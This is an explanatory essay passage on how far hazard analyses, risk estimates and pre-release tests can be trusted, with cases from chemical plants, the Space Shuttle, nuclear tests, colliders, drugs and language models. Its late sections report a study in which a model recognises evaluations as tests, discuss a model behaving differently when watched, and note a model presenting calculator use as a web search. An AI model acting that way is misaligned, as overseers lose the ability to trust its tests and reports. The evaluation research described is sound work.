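Accident records are biased too, because a weakness that a review finds and engineers fix causes no accident. The records therefore over-represent the weaknesses that reviews missed, which makes reviews look worse than they are. This is less of a problem for Shebl and colleagues, because the incidents they used happened before the FMEA teams met.

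There is also a bias in the other direction, because the records omit any weakness that no reviewer foresaw and that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Three years of hospital incident records will include many omitted doses but may not include a disaster that happens once in thirty years. Caseley, Guerra and Froome note in *Measuring Hazard Identification* that accidents may not have revealed every hazard even by the time a system goes out of service.

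MacGregor's *Results Matter* cites an analysis of 21 major accidents at American industrial sites between 1998 and 2008. The accidents killed 39 people, and the most frequent contributing failure was that the hazard review had missed a credible cause.

### Two teams, one system

Before launching a new drone, when there is no accident record yet, a company can ask two teams to search the same system for weaknesses separately and then compare their lists. If a weakness appears on only one list, the other team may have missed it.

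Caseley and colleagues had a rare chance to do this when two companies competed for a British defence contract for equipment on a vehicle or other mobile land platform. Both companies worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and they spent 344 and 350 hours on the early safety work. Halfway through, one had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, excluding those from optional features that the customer later dropped. Only 22 hazards were on both lists.

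Some omissions were surprisingly basic. One company had no entry for excessive vibration, and the other had none for inadequate ventilation. The final lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The Ministry of Defence then told the winning company about some of the hazards it might have overlooked.

Some differences between the lists were not oversights, because the companies had different designs and a hazard could exist in only one design. An auditor also had to decide which entries meant the same thing. For example, one company had written "human error", while the other had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. A different auditor compared the final lists, so some of the improvement could be due to looser matching.

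Teams in other fields have also produced quite different lists. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent two hours answering "what if" questions about each step of the work and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a hospital version of FMEA and found 72.

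Each group found fewer than half of the risks on the other's list. Their lists also overlapped little with the risks the service already knew about from staff interviews and investigations of past incidents. The same facilitators ran both workshops, which, if it had any effect, should have made the lists more alike.

Even with a systematic method like HAZOP, analysts can find different hazards. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had analysts examine the same object independently and found "obvious deficiencies" in how well they identified the causes of accidents. One reason was that HAZOP guides the search but doesn't dictate every step, so the results depend on the analyst. Caseley and colleagues mention that in one of these experiments, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

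MacGregor compared HAZOP with a rival method in which an analyst follows the flow through a plant and lists what could fail along the way. At two oil and gas sites, the HAZOP teams had listed 58 and 67 distinct causes of trouble, against 93 and 119 with the rival method. MacGregor is a consultant who argues for the rival method, and a longer list of causes doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents. At one site, the HAZOP team kept pace with the analyst in the first two sections of the plant, but in the last section it listed only two causes to the analyst's ten. MacGregor suspects that the team was tired or running out of time. The HAZOP team at the second site showed no such decline, and its list included forest fires and hailstorms, which don't appear on engineering drawings.

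### Estimating what everyone missed

Comparing two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses are on neither. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, tag them, let them go, and fish again later. If half the fish in the new catch have tags, the biologists probably tagged about half the fish in the lake.

Suppose Anna and Ben review the drone service separately. Anna finds 40 weaknesses, Ben finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Anna has therefore found 20 of Ben's 30, or two thirds. If she finds two thirds of weaknesses in general, then her 40 are two thirds of the total, and the total is 60. The quick way to calculate this is to multiply the two lists and divide by the overlap:

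40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Anna and Ben have listed 50 different weaknesses between them (40 + 30 − 20). That leaves about ten that neither has seen.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that Anna is no more likely to find a weakness if Ben found it. It also assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is very realistic, and when they fail, the estimate is usually too low.

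Suppose Anna and Ben are both mechanical engineers. The aircraft has 60 weaknesses of the kind they know how to look for. The service has another 40 in the way people work, such as a flight director whose screen doesn't show vibrations. Neither Anna nor Ben thinks to look for those, so they write the same lists as before and the estimate is still 60. But the true total is 100, and 50 weaknesses remain unseen instead of ten. Suokas and Pyy's result suggests this worry is realistic, because the methods they examined were twice as good at finding physical causes as at finding causes in management and information.

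The estimate is also too low if some weaknesses are more obvious than others. Suppose there are 40 obvious weaknesses, which Anna and Ben each have a 90% chance of noticing, and 60 subtle ones, which they each have a 10% chance of noticing. Each of them will list about 42 weaknesses (36 obvious and six subtle), and about 33 will be on both lists. The estimated total is 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53. They have found 51 between them, so by this estimate they have missed only two or three, when they have actually missed 49.

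Halfway through the defence project, the estimate was 45 × 33 / 22, or 67.5 hazards, while the two lists together contained 56. By the end, the estimate was 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47, and the lists contained 46. Taken literally, the final estimate means that only one hazard was left to find. Caseley and colleagues conclude that each company had found at least 85% of the hazards, and suggest that this may be a reasonable result early in a project.

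They warn that easy hazards can bias the estimate, but treat the common safety standard and the similar quality of the two teams as reasons for more confidence. These similarities help if the aim is to compare the two companies fairly, but they make the estimate of unseen hazards less reliable. Both teams used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects, so they could easily have missed the same hazards. It would be safer to treat 47 as a minimum.

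An estimate can also be too high. If Anna examines mainly the aircraft and Ben mainly the control room, their lists will hardly overlap, even if both reviewers are thorough. The overlap will also look too small if they describe the same weakness so differently that nobody recognises the match. In the warfarin workshops, the small overlap would imply that each group had found less than half of the risks. But the groups used different methods, which may have led them to different risks, and many entries matched only in part.

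The drone company would do better to choose reviewers who are unlike each other. If a mechanical engineer and someone who has worked night shifts in a control room list nearly the same weaknesses, that is better evidence that little is missing than if two engineers from the same office do. Potts and colleagues likewise recommend using several methods and combining them with information from past incidents. Using several methods is uncommon, at least in radiotherapy, where 49 of the 62 published analyses covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used only one. A hospital that relies on one team and one method gets only one list, so it can't calculate an overlap.

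## How far can the numbers in a risk analysis be trusted?

After listing the weaknesses in a project, a team has to judge how likely each one is to cause harm. Governments rely on these judgements when, for example, they decide how close to a chemical plant people may build houses. One way to check how reliable the judgements are is to have several expert teams analyse the same plant and compare their results.

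### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

The European Commission paid for such a comparison, called ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001, about a decade after a similar one. Seven teams from research institutes, a consultancy, a university and Britain's safety regulator analysed a store that supplied ammonia to a fertiliser factory (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks. Every team received the same documents and could visit the site once.

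Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that all seven teams identified the most severe accidents, although no two teams searched in exactly the same way. Each team also listed some accidents that others had left out.

The teams agreed much less about how often the accidents would happen. The largest disagreement was about a loading arm, the jointed pipe through which a truck delivers its ammonia. Six of the seven teams estimated how often it would break or come loose; the other didn't use probabilities. The most optimistic team expected this about once in 6.7 million years and the most pessimistic about once in 480 years, which is 14,000 times as often.

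That was after the organisers had tried to remove misunderstandings. In the first round, the teams had to work out many details of the plant. For one ten-inch pipe, they assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed it was in use for 20 hours a year while another assumed 8,000. The organisers then told everyone to use 10 metres and 8,000 hours, and made similar rules for the other accidents.

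| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The shared assumptions removed most of the disagreement about pipes but little of the disagreement about loading arms. The teams disagreed more about the truck's tank than before, because one of them raised its estimate by a factor of more than 600.

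### Why the estimates differed

Most of the factor of 14,000 comes from one team's estimate. The other five estimates differ by a factor of 40. The team considered four ways the truck's connection could fail: the arm breaks, the truck moves while still attached, a flange (the rim where two pipes join) is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. It could find failure data only for the first, so it guessed the figures for the other three, and those guesses made up nearly all of its total.

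This team's estimate isn't necessarily the least accurate, although Lauridsen and colleagues call it exceptionally pessimistic. Drivers sometimes pull away with a hose attached, and the other teams may have covered such mistakes in their general failure rates or may have missed them. The comparison shows that some teams were badly wrong, but we can't tell which because nobody knows the true frequency.

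Teams also used different databases, or took different numbers from the same one. Some included valves and flanges in the failure rate of a pipe, while others counted only the pipe. They disagreed about what they were estimating, too. To some, a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof.

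Sometimes the science was weak too. If a ship's tank burst, ammonia would pour onto the river, and the teams' estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. Their estimates of how far away the gas could kill people in calm weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

The teams' ranking of the accidents was more reliable. All six teams that used probabilities put the bursting truck tank among the least likely accidents, and four of them put the ship's loading arm first. Most of them would have given a manager fairly similar advice about which accident to work on. But the teams' danger zones ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, so their advice to a planner on how far from the pressurised tanks to allow houses would have varied widely.

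The seventh team ranked accidents by how many separate safeguards would have to fail first. It rated accidents with the truck's tank among the most likely and accidents with the ship's loading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' rankings. Counting safeguards doesn't show how good they are, so the drone company's two batteries would count as two safeguards even if the same faulty charger could ruin both.

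Analysts may disagree less in practice than they did in the exercise, because they normally spend more time with a plant's staff. Widely different estimates can also lead to the same decision. The organisers had invented an unusually dense population around the store, and every team that calculated the risk to these people found it above the Dutch limit. For an accident expected once in 100,000 years, the limit was ten deaths, and the estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000.

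Analysts can underestimate how uncertain their numbers are. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range for its own estimate was much narrower than the differences between the teams' estimates.

### Multiplying ranks

Even if rankings are more reliable than frequencies, an analysis that uses only rankings can still put risks in the wrong order. This can happen with the FMEA scores that many companies use, because they multiply ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection.

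The ratings are ranks, so they show order but not how far apart things are. A runner who finishes fourth hasn't taken twice as long as the one who finishes second. Multiplying the ratings treats a failure with an occurrence rating of 6 as twice as likely as one rated 3, when the real difference may be much larger.

Suppose the drone company gives an occurrence rating of 10 to a fault that appears on every flight, and each step down the scale means a fault is ten times rarer. A detection rating of 3 means technicians miss the fault 30% of the time, and a 9 means they miss it 90% of the time. Either of the following faults will bring down the drone if technicians miss it.

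| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped propeller | 8 | 6 (1 in 10,000 flights) | 3 | 144 | 3 in 100,000 flights |
| Cracked motor mount | 8 | 3 (1 in 10 million flights) | 9 | 216 | 9 in 100 million flights |

If the company makes 1,000 flights a day, chipped propellers will cause a crash about once a month and cracked mounts about once in 30 years. But cracked mounts have the higher score, so engineers who followed the scores would fix them first.

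The scores are also a poor guide to which improvement is worth buying. A tougher propeller that chipped a tenth as often would lower the propeller's score by 24 points. A brighter inspection lamp that let technicians catch 20% of cracked mounts instead of 10% would lower the mount's score by the same amount. But the propeller would prevent about ten crashes a year, while the lamp would prevent about one crash every 270 years.

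How badly the scores mislead depends on the scale a company uses. The company could avoid the problem by entering actual frequencies in the table and multiplying those, but it would then need the kind of failure data the ASSURANCE teams disagreed about.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew often enough to test predictions of its risk against results. The shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

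NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or one in every 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was much closer, and would have made the chance 39%.

The managers could have checked their estimate against the record of earlier rockets. Feynman cited a study of almost 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters. About 1 in 25 had failed. Feynman thought that with great care NASA might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets hadn't carried people. Carrying people was a reason to take more care, but it wasn't evidence that the extra care had made the shuttle a thousand times safer.

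Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early missions. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of losing a shuttle on each of the first flights, and put it at about 1 in 10. At that risk, the chance of completing the 24 missions before Challenger's last flight without a loss was only about 8%, so either NASA had been lucky or the new estimate was too high. Unlike anyone working in 1981, the analysts also knew what had destroyed two shuttles.

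### When the analysis itself is wrong

An analyst can use good data, multiply the right quantities and still get the wrong answer because of a hidden mistake in the reasoning. In their first calculation for the two batteries, the drone company's engineers did the arithmetic correctly but assumed that the batteries failed independently, and the true risk was fifty times higher than they calculated.

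Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility matters most when the stated risk is tiny and the possible harm is enormous. A calculated probability is only the chance of harm if the analysis is sound. To get the overall chance, one has to add the chance of harm if the analysis is flawed:

P(harm) = P(harm if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

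Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. It looks convincing, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe will happen. The overall risk is then:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the analysis, so making the calculation more precise would hardly help. If the analysts reduced their stated risk to one in a trillion, the overall risk would still be about one in a million.

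Ord and colleagues defend the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw with evidence from fields where people count mistakes. One statistical study estimated that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even then, they would retract only papers whose flaws somebody noticed. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a wrong dose can kill.

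A risk analysis can be wrong in three ways. The scientific theory may be wrong or incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactive decay heats it from within. The theory may be sound but the model built from it may leave something out. Or the calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The chance of a mistake grows with the length of the calculation. If a calculation has 30 steps and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

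When an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in it is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than stated, not lower, because nearly any other value would be higher. When the stated risk is 30%, it is reasonable to think a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower.

The other 1 in 1,000, the chance of harm if the analysis is flawed, is harder to defend. An activity can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If the chance of harm given a flaw were one in a million instead, the overall risk in the example would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what value to use. Their formula is therefore more useful for showing that a stated risk of one in a billion is unreliable than for producing a number to replace it.

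The correction also matters less for larger risks. A 10% risk might become 10.001%. The drone company's risk is somewhere in between. Suppose its analysis shows that it meets the European target of one death per million flight hours, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is badly flawed and the true rate is one death per 10,000 hours. That chance roughly doubles the expected number of deaths.

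### Two nuclear predictions

In the 1940s and 1950s, scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, made two predictions about nuclear reactions. A mistake in either could have been deadly, and only one was correct.

Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the scientists involved worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Enough heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat that would fuse more nuclei, and so on around the world. Three physicists argued against this in a report from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates to 1946, the year after the test.

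A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes easily through transparent air. Wherever the physicists were unsure, they made the most dangerous assumption, for example, that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. The losses were still larger than the gains at every temperature.

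The physicists were worried that the margin shrank as the temperature rose. At the narrowest point, energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature, and in a larger fireball, electrons would lose still more energy through collisions with light. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

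They gave no probability of disaster. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, nevertheless reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that it had turned out to be slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that the figure was far too high.

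The failed prediction was for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers expected an explosion of about five or six megatons and got 15. They had counted on lithium-6, which made up 40% of the lithium in the fuel, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which made up the rest. Ord and colleagues write that lithium-7 contributed most of the energy. That is the usual explanation, although the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says the full reasons for the miscalculation are still classified.

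Fallout reached three populated atolls and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. It also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September.

The missing reaction was only part of the reason for this harm. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, shows that 15 megatons was "not a total surprise". Scientists on the test staff had asked the designers to estimate the largest possible explosion as well as the most likely one, and 15 megatons was within that upper limit. The test's commanders used the upper limit to protect people and the likely figure to protect equipment. The head of the scientific group had aircraft keep a distance based on an even larger explosion, which may have saved their crews.

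But according to Kunkle and Ristvet, the atolls would have been contaminated even if the bomb had worked exactly as designed. The mushroom cloud would still have been huge, and because the bomb stood on a coral reef, the explosion threw up heavy particles that soon fell back to earth. The commanders had marked out a sector where they thought dangerous fallout might land, and their rules did not allow it to include inhabited islands. Predicting the bomb's power exactly would not have corrected their mistake about the fallout.

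The two cases suggest that an upper limit deserves more trust than a best estimate. The upper limits held in both the atmosphere study and Castle Bravo, but the designers' best estimate for Castle Bravo failed because it left out one reaction. A limit can also fail if the danger comes from something the analysts never considered. The atmosphere report mentions a remote possibility that the fire could spread in some less simple way than the one analysed.

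### Adding an independent argument

Critics feared that a particle collider, which smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, asks whether the theoretical work on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, could be as flawed as the Los Alamos scientists' work on Castle Bravo.

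Physicists had theoretical reasons to dismiss both fears, and an argument that relied much less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Moon should no longer exist.

A separate argument like this can greatly lower the estimated risk. Suppose the theoretical argument and the cosmic-ray argument each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is one in a million. If the chance of harm when both fail is 1 in 1,000, the possibility of flaws adds one in a billion to the risk, compared with one in a million when there is only one argument.

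As with the drone's batteries, the benefit depends on the two arguments being independent. If 5% of flaws affect both, perhaps because the arguments share a mistaken assumption, the added risk rises to about 50 in a billion.

The cosmic-ray argument also had to be revised. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would probably fly away at great speed, while one made in a head-on collision in a collider might move slowly enough to react with the matter around it. For the RHIC, a collider at Brookhaven in the United States, one group of physicists dealt with this by estimating how many strangelets would end up inside stars and make them explode. They concluded that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over ten years of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the reasoning, so the chance of an error somewhere could easily be larger than the estimated risk.

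Kent objects that even this limit is not obviously low enough. With six billion people on Earth, a risk at that limit would mean an average of 120 deaths, though Kent stresses that the true risk could be far lower. A second group of reviewers had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They maintained that the theoretical arguments were convincing by themselves.

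Tegmark and Bostrom found another gap in the RHIC's safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this by using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues emphasise that the original argument was flawed, but its conclusion that the collider was safe still held after the correction.

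Giddings and Mangano give three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not destroy the Earth, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Several theories predict that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If one didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

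Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10^40 (a one followed by 40 zeros) in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of a mistake in the estimate is far larger than that. The three arguments are much better evidence of safety than the number. Ord and colleagues considered the arguments significantly stronger together than any one alone, but did not think they should be the final word when the whole planet was at stake.

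Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether an analysis correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. The drone company can't wait millions of flight hours to find out whether its predicted death rate is right. But if the same analysis predicts that a parachute will open once every 1,000 flight hours and parachutes are opening once every 100, the company's engineers will know within weeks that something is wrong.

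## What can testing before release show about rare or delayed harm?

A clean test record limits how dangerous something is likely to be, but that limit can be surprisingly high. For example, if a drone company's parachute rope holds in all 100 test drops, it could still be too weak to rely on, because a rope that snaps on 3% of drops has about a 5% chance of passing that test.

### The rule of three

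Suppose every trial has the same chance p of causing harm, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row cause no harm is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

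p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation is safe because they have never seen it go wrong. Eypasch and colleagues use the rule for more than 30 patients; with fewer, it gives a limit that is somewhat too high. The true rate of harm may be much lower than the limit, or zero.

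If a drug trial with 3,000 patients causes no serious harm, the limit is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 of them could suffer serious harm. If a language model answers a million test queries without a failure, the limit is three in a million, which allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion queries. People send such models billions of queries every day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), so those failures could happen in less than a day.

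A trial can easily miss a harm that would affect many people after release. If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including anyone the drug harms, but about 100 people would be harmed if a million used it.

The drone company would have to fly three million hours without a death to show by testing alone that it meets the European target of one death per million flight hours. With 100 drones flying eight hours a day, this would take about ten years, and a major software update could make much of the record irrelevant.

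Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic because it ignores what people knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends combining the test results with earlier knowledge. For example, if the drone company's parachute maker has sold thousands of similar parachutes, the estimate should include their record. This approach helps less with a technology that has no close predecessor.

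Combining several upper limits also compounds the pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the parachute and the warning siren each pass 100 tests. If each really failed 3% of the time, the chance of both passing every test would be only 0.25%, so a fault tree that uses 3% for both is much more cautious than it appears.

### When a clean test shows less than the rule implies

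The rule can also understate the risk, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use, the trials are independent, and any harm appears before the tests end.

Drug trials often don't resemble real use. *How safe are new drugs* (Lexchin, 2014) reports that the patients in them tend to be fairly similar. Many trials also have a run-in period, when people likely to do badly may drop out before researchers assign patients to a treatment. If a trial finds no harm in 3,000 patients but none of them has kidney disease, the result sets no upper limit on how often the drug harms people who do.

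An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Often the test was recognisable from its format, such as an exam-style question. This doesn't prove that the model behaved better when tested, but if a model did, running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

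Trials are not independent when many of them repeat the same few tests. Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 different questions, 1,000 times each, and gets a million safe answers. If harm depends only on which question is asked, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit on the share of dangerous questions is three in 1,000, not three in a million.

Asking each question once can also miss harmful answers, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained to refuse them. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when they collected 10,000 answers to each.

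Small changes in wording can also make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues estimated that another small model, Phi-4, had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. They then had a different AI model reword the question 25 times, without trying to trick Phi-4, and one of the rewordings raised the chance to about one in five.

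Testing more people doesn't help with delayed harm. A one-year trial can't show a cancer that takes ten years to develop, even with three million patients. In Lexchin's Canadian data, regulators or companies withdrew synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone drug, after more than 21 years because of a risk of cancer. They withdrew pergolide, a drug that acts like the brain chemical dopamine, after 16 years because it damaged heart valves. We can't infer from these delays how long the harm took to develop in each patient, since doctors may also have been slow to connect it to the drug.

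### What happened after drugs were approved

Medicine has the best records of harms discovered after testing. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 new cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Accelerated approval gives patients earlier access to drugs for serious conditions, based on indirect signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumour. The FDA took a safety action on 36 of the drugs (69.2%) after approval, and half of the first actions came within 2.2 years.

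Most of these actions were fairly mild. The FDA added new warnings and precautions to the labels of 33 drugs. Six drugs got a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, and two left the market for safety reasons.

Downing and colleagues (2017) studied new drugs approved in the US between 2001 and 2010. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of them later needed a significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning. The same review cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years.

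Withdrawals are much rarer. Lexchin found that 22 (4.2%) of the 528 new substances Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 had left the market by October 2013, half of them within about three and a half years of approval. Two of the 22 were withdrawn for lack of benefit, and another after concerns about how the company had run its trials. The share withdrawn hardly changed between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Half of the withdrawn drugs had received no serious safety warning beforehand.

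Many people may already be taking a drug by the time it is withdrawn. The painkiller rofecoxib was the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada in 2003, the year before its maker withdrew it because of harm to the heart and circulation.

A new warning may mean that monitoring is working, so these figures are not failure rates for drug testing. Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, examined 214 US drugs for rare diseases and found that 69% later had a safety-related change to their labels, but none left the market permanently for safety reasons. They interpret this as timely action by the regulator, and argue that patients with few other options shouldn't have to wait until every safety question has an answer. One leukaemia drug, ponatinib, left the market for two months in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. It returned for a narrower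 group of patients, for whom the FDA judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The figures also depend on how closely people look for harm. Among the cancer drugs, the FDA took safety actions on 12 of the 13 whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, but on only 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may find more harm, although the FDA may also have asked for those analyses because it was already worried about the drugs.

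Another problem is that approval records omit the drugs that trials stopped, so they can't show what share of dangerous drugs testing catches. In Canada, 22 approved drugs were later withdrawn. Testing would have caught about 90% of the dangerous drugs if trials had stopped 200 of them, but only about half if trials had stopped 20.

Some warnings issued after approval concern dangers that testing could have found. Two of the Canadian drugs received a serious warning only 20 days after approval, and Lexchin asks whether the regulator already knew about the danger.

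Studies after approval are often too small to find rare harms. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) reports that nearly 90% of new US drugs come with required follow-up studies, but only 31% of the requirements are for clinical trials, patient registries or studies that follow patients over time. For 37 drugs without a requirement for new clinical studies, it found 600 trials that companies had run anyway, with a median of 44 participants. By the rule of three, a harm that appeared in none of the 44 could still affect about 7% of patients.

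### Replaying real conversations

AI developers can make their tests more like real use by reusing past conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the new model would give such replies after release.

The forecasts were fairly good for common problems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a problem that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies might have been forecast at 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, and it concerned the model using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the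 simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of real use closely enough.

In 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, the replay method predicted GPT-5.4's rate more closely than a guess that the rate would not change, but it was no better on average. It did better where a forecast is most useful, beating the guess in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Replaying conversations is still largely limited by the rule of three. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. Williams and colleagues propose replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the bias this introduces. But they note that even this could miss failures caused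 by a new ability that the old conversations never used.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Even if a model passes every test, its answers contain information about how close it came to failing. A question that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, though both will almost certainly get a safe answer on the first attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information to forecast failures at a larger scale than they had tested.

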